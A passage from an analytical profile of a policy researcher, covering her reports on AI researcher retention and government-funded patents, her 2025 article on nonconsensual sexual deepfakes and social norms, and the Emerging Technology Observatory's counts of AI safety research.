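| Highest h-index | 77 | 56 (73%) |

The correct range is 73 to 85 percent. This error has little effect on the argument, but the way people were chosen for the lists matters more. Only papers written at a US institution counted, so a researcher who moved to Beijing or Zurich in 2013 and did excellent work there would probably not appear. The report therefore measures retention among people who had already stayed in the United States long enough to build a record there. Abdulla and Chahal acknowledge in an endnote that this may have raised the 87 percent figure. A better test would follow everyone who arrived, or who finished a doctorate, in a given year.

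Most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers were over 45 and had probably come to the United States before 2010, when some routes to residence were easier. An Indian applicant for one common type of employment-based green card had waited at least four years in November 2010 and at least eleven in November 2022. Abdulla and Chahal worried that such delays could drive researchers away. A high stay rate among people who settled before the delays grew does not contradict that concern.

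China was the most common partner country for research, and 82 of the 217 researchers had written at least one AI paper with someone there. As with the Quad countries, this is partly because of the size of China's output, which was more than two and a half times that of any other country. Personal ties also seem to matter. On average, half of the AI papers by researchers born or educated abroad had a foreign co-author, compared with under 38 percent for the rest. Forty percent of the researchers born or educated abroad worked most often with people in their country of origin.

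### Patents from public money

Abdulla's last CSET report, *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends*, examines how much government-funded research ends up in patents. Before the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, federal agencies normally owned any patents from research they funded. The Act let the universities and companies that did the research keep the patents. Supporters thought agencies were wasting inventions. A Commerce Department official had told Congress in the 1970s that companies had licensed only about 5 percent of the government's 28,000 patents, although researchers have found those numbers hard to confirm.

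Abdulla and Corrigan sorted US patents granted from 1981 to 2020 into two groups. They called a patent a "Bayh-Dole patent" if it came at least partly from government-funded research, meaning that a federal agency was among its owners or its applicants disclosed federal support. The second group contained all other patents.

The number of Bayh-Dole patents rose from 1,635 in 1981 to 7,911 in 2020, but their share of all US patents stayed between 1.5 and 2.6 percent. Federal research spending grew by 72 percent after inflation, so the number of patents per dollar nearly tripled. That increase may reflect a general rise in patenting, since the number of other patents grew at about the same rate.

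The steady share cannot show whether the law worked. US patents take an average of 26 months to be approved, so most of those granted in 1981 came from applications made before the law existed. This makes 1981 a useful starting point, but one year does not establish the trend before the law. Abdulla and Corrigan cite research that university patents roughly quadrupled in the 15 years before the law, which some scholars take as a sign that the law followed the boom in academic patenting.

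Public money contributed most to patents in biology and defence. It helped produce about 18 percent of US biotechnology patents in 2020 and about 10 percent of weapons patents over the whole period. Of the 25 organisations with the most Bayh-Dole patents in biotechnology, 22 were universities and none were companies.

In AI, the share fell from 11 percent in 1989 to under 3 percent in 2020. In robotics, it fell from over 7 percent in 1994 to around 2 percent. Abdulla and Corrigan suggest that companies took over once the technology could make money. This fits the figures, and it could be true even if the government never cut its support, because the share falls whenever private patents grow faster. The starting point for AI is less certain, because the text dates the first AI patents to 1989 but a note under the chart implies that there were some from 1984. Abdulla and Corrigan also applied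 today's definition of AI to old patents. They think that a definition suited to each period might show an even larger role for government research in the early years.

The change in which agencies provided the funding is harder to explain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, supported less than 2 percent of Bayh-Dole patents in 1981 and over 30 percent in 2020. The number of patents it supported rose more than seventyfold, from at most 33 to about 2,400, while its budget roughly quadrupled after inflation. Better reporting of NIH support might explain part of the increase. In 2020, the Department of Defense supported 21 percent of Bayh-Dole patents and the Department of Energy supported 15 percent.

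The term "Bayh-Dole patent" covers more than the Bayh-Dole Act does, because it includes patents that the government itself owns. The dataset leaves out classified patents, of which there were about 5,800 in 2017, and this probably lowers the defence figures. It also leaves out inventions that only build on published government research. The 2 percent figure is therefore an estimate of the share of patents that federal money directly helped to produce, and the influence of public research on American invention must be wider.

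### The dispute over march-in rights

Congress let private owners keep these patents but gave the government "march-in rights". These allow an agency to force the owner to license an invention to others in certain cases, for example if the owner has made no effort to use it or cannot meet a public health need. No agency had done so by August 2023.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Angus King wanted the government to use the power against the makers of Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that came out of publicly funded research. The drug reportedly cost six times as much in the United States as in other countries. The law requires owners to make inventions available to the public "on reasonable terms", and the senators argued that the price broke this condition. Some think tanks and industry groups replied that forced licences would discourage companies from developing new products and go against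 the spirit of the law.

The two sides disagree about whether the law covers prices and how companies would react if it did. Taxpayers have a strong claim to affordable drugs because they paid for the research, but a company that expects to lose its exclusive rights may not pay for the trials that turn a discovery into a drug.

Abdulla and Corrigan took no side on march-in rights, but their counts suggest how widely agencies could use them. Only about 8 percent of pharmaceutical patents came from government-funded research, and an agency could not march in on the rest. Even for a drug like Xtandi, a rival manufacturer would need permission to use any privately funded patents that also covered it. But one patent can protect a very valuable drug, so the government-funded patents could account for much more or much less than 8 percent of spending on medicines. Abdulla and Corrigan called for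 research on patent licences and on the economic effects of march-in rights.

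## After CSET: her writing on deepfakes and the Observatory's AI safety figures, 2023 to 2026

After CSET, Abdulla went to Northwestern University in Illinois. On her 2025 profile, she calls herself a "PhD/JD student" in Media, Technology, and Society, meaning she is studying for both a doctorate and a law degree. She is probably in the university's joint programme. The student newspaper, The Daily Northwestern, reported in April 2023 that the programme started in 2006 and had 23 students that spring.

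Northwestern University describes the doctorate as a flexible program that students put together from across the university. Its subjects include the effects of digital media, how people interact with computers, and the policies of media institutions.

In June 2025 Abdulla and her adviser gave their first presentation together, at the annual conference of the International Communication Association. Their project is about contested values in urban surveillance and violence prevention. She described it as unfinished and gave no results. That October she argued in *Desensitized to tyranny*, an essay on her Substack newsletter, that constant crisis had numbed people to emergencies such as the presence of the National Guard in Chicago. Her article on deepfakes is also about what people come to accept as normal.

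### Deepfakes and social norms

*Are Deepfakes "Ab"Normal Enough?*, published in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2025, concerns deepfakes that show real people in sexual images or videos without their consent. It is Abdulla's clearest public statement on a risk from AI. When she shared the article in September, she wrote, "Policy can set rules, but culture defines what people actually do." She considers a shift in norms essential to managing such risks.

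Her subject closely matches the theme of the magazine's July/August 2025 issue, gender and sexuality in online safety. According to IEEE Security & Privacy's *Call For Papers*, the editors wanted research and commentary, including work on reducing harm while protecting sexual expression.

Abdulla presents nonconsensual deepfakes as the latest form of image-based sexual abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), a survey of over 16,000 adults in ten countries, defines this abuse as creating, taking or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them. By that definition, making an intimate deepfake of someone without their consent is abuse, even if the maker labels it "AI-generated" or never shows it to anyone.

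She argues that social and technical factors may together enable the abuse, and proposes a framework for shifting norms to reduce it. Norms here are shared ideas about what other people do and what they approve of. A teenager about to run a classmate's photograph through an app may not know the law, but will have a good idea of whether friends would laugh or be disgusted.

Other researchers give examples of the enabling factors. Flynn et al. (2025) interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, and stress how easily people can now make deepfakes. Profit is another factor. An article published by USENIX, a computing research association, describes "nudification" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Most pay commissions of up to 50 percent to people who bring in customers, and some let outsiders build their own sites on the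 same software. One advertises over 100,000 daily users. A visitor who believes that number may well conclude that making fake nudes is normal, so these businesses are pushing the norm in the opposite direction from Abdulla.

Most people don't think it normal. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, some of them sexual. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making these without consent, and opposed sharing them even more. Miranda Wei and Elissa Redmiles, two of the survey's four authors, were also guest editors of the special issue. Opinion does vary with the circumstances. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to see how judgments change with the target's identity, the relationship between the people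 involved and the use of the content. Earlier surveys also found some people more lenient about viewing such images than about making them.

So the norm Abdulla wants to strengthen already exists, at least as an opinion people give in surveys. There is still room to change attitudes to viewing deepfakes and to correct the impression that everybody does it. Any such effort would have to condemn the lack of consent without condemning consensual sexual images, because general disapproval of nudity would add to victims' shame.

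It is much less clear that disapproval restrains the people who make deepfakes. Flynn and her co-authors were interested in how perpetrators justify and minimise what they did. Somebody who insists it was only a joke presumably knows that others would object, and uses the excuse to get around the norm. A stronger norm might make that excuse harder to believe, but it would do little to stop a man who wants to humiliate a former partner, since he is counting on other people being shocked.

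### The Take It Down Act and determined abusers

By 2023, 48 American states had some kind of law against image-based sexual abuse, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a federal one. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or computer-generated, and requires platforms to remove them promptly after a complaint. It deals with distribution, so it doesn't apply to someone who makes a deepfake and never shares it. The United Kingdom has gone further and made creating one a crime, but the police will rarely hear of an image that is kept private, so norms could add most in these cases.

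In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened to sexual deepfakes around the time the Act passed. The House of Representatives approved it on 28 April 2025. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, announced it was closing because a service provider had dropped it. The researchers followed three other sites for 48 weeks, until the end of September 2025. One was the anonymous forum 4chan. They don't name the other two, to avoid sending visitors there.

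To judge the effect, they estimated how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events. For each site, they combined other kinds of pornographic content into a mix, called a synthetic control, whose weekly activity had tracked that of the deepfakes before the events. They used the mix's later activity as the estimate. If the law and the closure had deterred people, deepfake activity should have fallen below it.

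Activity stayed at or above the forecast on all three sites. Users posted and requested more deepfakes, and in some cases new contributors joined. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the sites were taking material down. They conclude that many users knew about the law and continued anyway.

This supports Abdulla's point that rules alone don't determine what people do, but the study ended before all of the law applied, because the Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up their removal procedures. On one of the unnamed sites, activity had already risen before the House vote. Better image generators could also have increased the number of deepfakes without affecting other pornography, and a synthetic control would not separate that increase from the effect of the law. The comparison leaves out the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so the total across all sites could have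 fallen. Any drop would probably be modest, because MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors and each of the unnamed sites had more than 10,000 in the relevant categories.

The same result is a problem for an approach that relies on norms. Users of these forums live in societies that condemn what they do, but they do it anyway. They are mostly anonymous, so nobody they know will think less of them, and some online communities are eager to help with requests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro name financial gain as one of the main motives, along with curiosity, power and revenge. Norms seem most likely to work on people motivated by curiosity. They also seem most likely to work in schools and workplaces, where abusers increasingly find their victims and have to face people who know both of them.

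For the others, restricting the tools may be more effective. Flynn et al. recommend that countries work together to regulate the availability of deepfake tools, as well as searches and advertisements for them. MrDeepfakes closed when it lost a supplier, although its users had other places to go. Abdulla calls norm change essential, which is compatible with these measures. But none of these studies tested an attempt to change norms, so they offer no direct evidence that her proposal would work.

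### The Observatory's counts of AI safety research

The ETO published its two widely quoted sets of figures on AI safety research in April 2024 and April 2025, after Abdulla had left CSET. Neither post has a by-line, and Semafor, a news site that received the first set before publication, credited the organisation without naming a researcher. Readers who know Abdulla's counts of AI papers may still connect her with the figures, and the ETO directs readers to the Country Activity Tracker, which she helped create, for more on the subject.

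The Emerging Technology Observatory published the definition behind the figures earlier, on 20 June 2023, around the time that Abdulla left. Members of CSET's analytic staff helped write it and tested it by labelling articles. She could have been one of them, but there is no evidence that she was.

The figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*, which it published a year later.

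| | April 2024 post | April 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
| AI safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
| Share of all AI research | 2% | About 2% |
| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% |
| Average citations per article (all AI articles) | 33 (16) | 28 (16) |
| Articles with American authors | 40% | 30% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
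| Articles with European authors | 19% | 18% |
| American share of the most-cited tenth | 58% | 44% |

The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled in each period, but their share stayed near 2 percent because the rest of AI research was growing too.

"AI safety" has a very broad meaning here, covering any research focused on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on biased algorithms, explaining a model's decisions, data that an attacker has tampered with, and keeping AI in line with human values. Someone mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI would count far fewer papers. The definition leaves out most research on privacy, theoretical arguments about ethics, and studies that count research, so Abdulla's own CSET reports would not qualify. Her deepfakes article is harder to classify, because educating users normally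 counts but public policy often doesn't.

The ETO's team used a classifier to count AI safety articles. To train it, they first wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, based on keywords and other clues such as the year of publication. They checked the rules against articles that staff had labelled and kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time when they flagged something. They then used the rules together to roughly label a much larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on these labels. They ran it on the English-language AI articles in CSET's merged corpus, so any mistake about which articles are about AI carries over into the safety count.

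The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that the classifier wrongly labels some articles as safety research. Such errors distort the count more when the category is this small. If 2,000 of 100,000 AI articles are really about safety, a classifier that finds all of them but also mislabels 1 percent of the other 98,000 will count 2,980, almost 50 percent too many. The 2 percent figure is good evidence that safety was a small part of AI research, but the true share could easily be 1 or 3 percent.

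Comparisons between the two posts are even riskier. The ETO said in 2025 that American authors had lost "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans among the most-cited articles, and that the change might not mean anything, but by its own figures the American lead shrank from 43 points to 27. The fall in the overall American share, from 40 to 30 percent, is also hard to explain by one year's change, since five of the six years are the same in both posts. For one year to explain it, only about one in seven of the 2023 articles could have had an American author. More likely, the ETO's underlying data changed between the two posts.

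China's 12 percent excludes articles published only in Chinese, as do Abdulla's counts of robotics papers. Semafor reported that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure describes what researchers there publish for readers of English, and they may write about safety more or less often in Chinese.

Semafor also pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. Such a funder might welcome a finding that the field is neglected. But the broad definition suggests that the funding didn't bias the figures, because a narrower one would have made the field look even smaller.

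As of mid-July 2026, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) had published no newer count on its blog, so its latest figures stop at 2023. A newer count might leave out more of the work, since large technology companies were already publishing less of their research by 2024, according to Semafor. In March 2026 the ETO announced it was retiring PARAT, the company tracker that CSET had introduced in a series of snapshots while Abdulla worked there.
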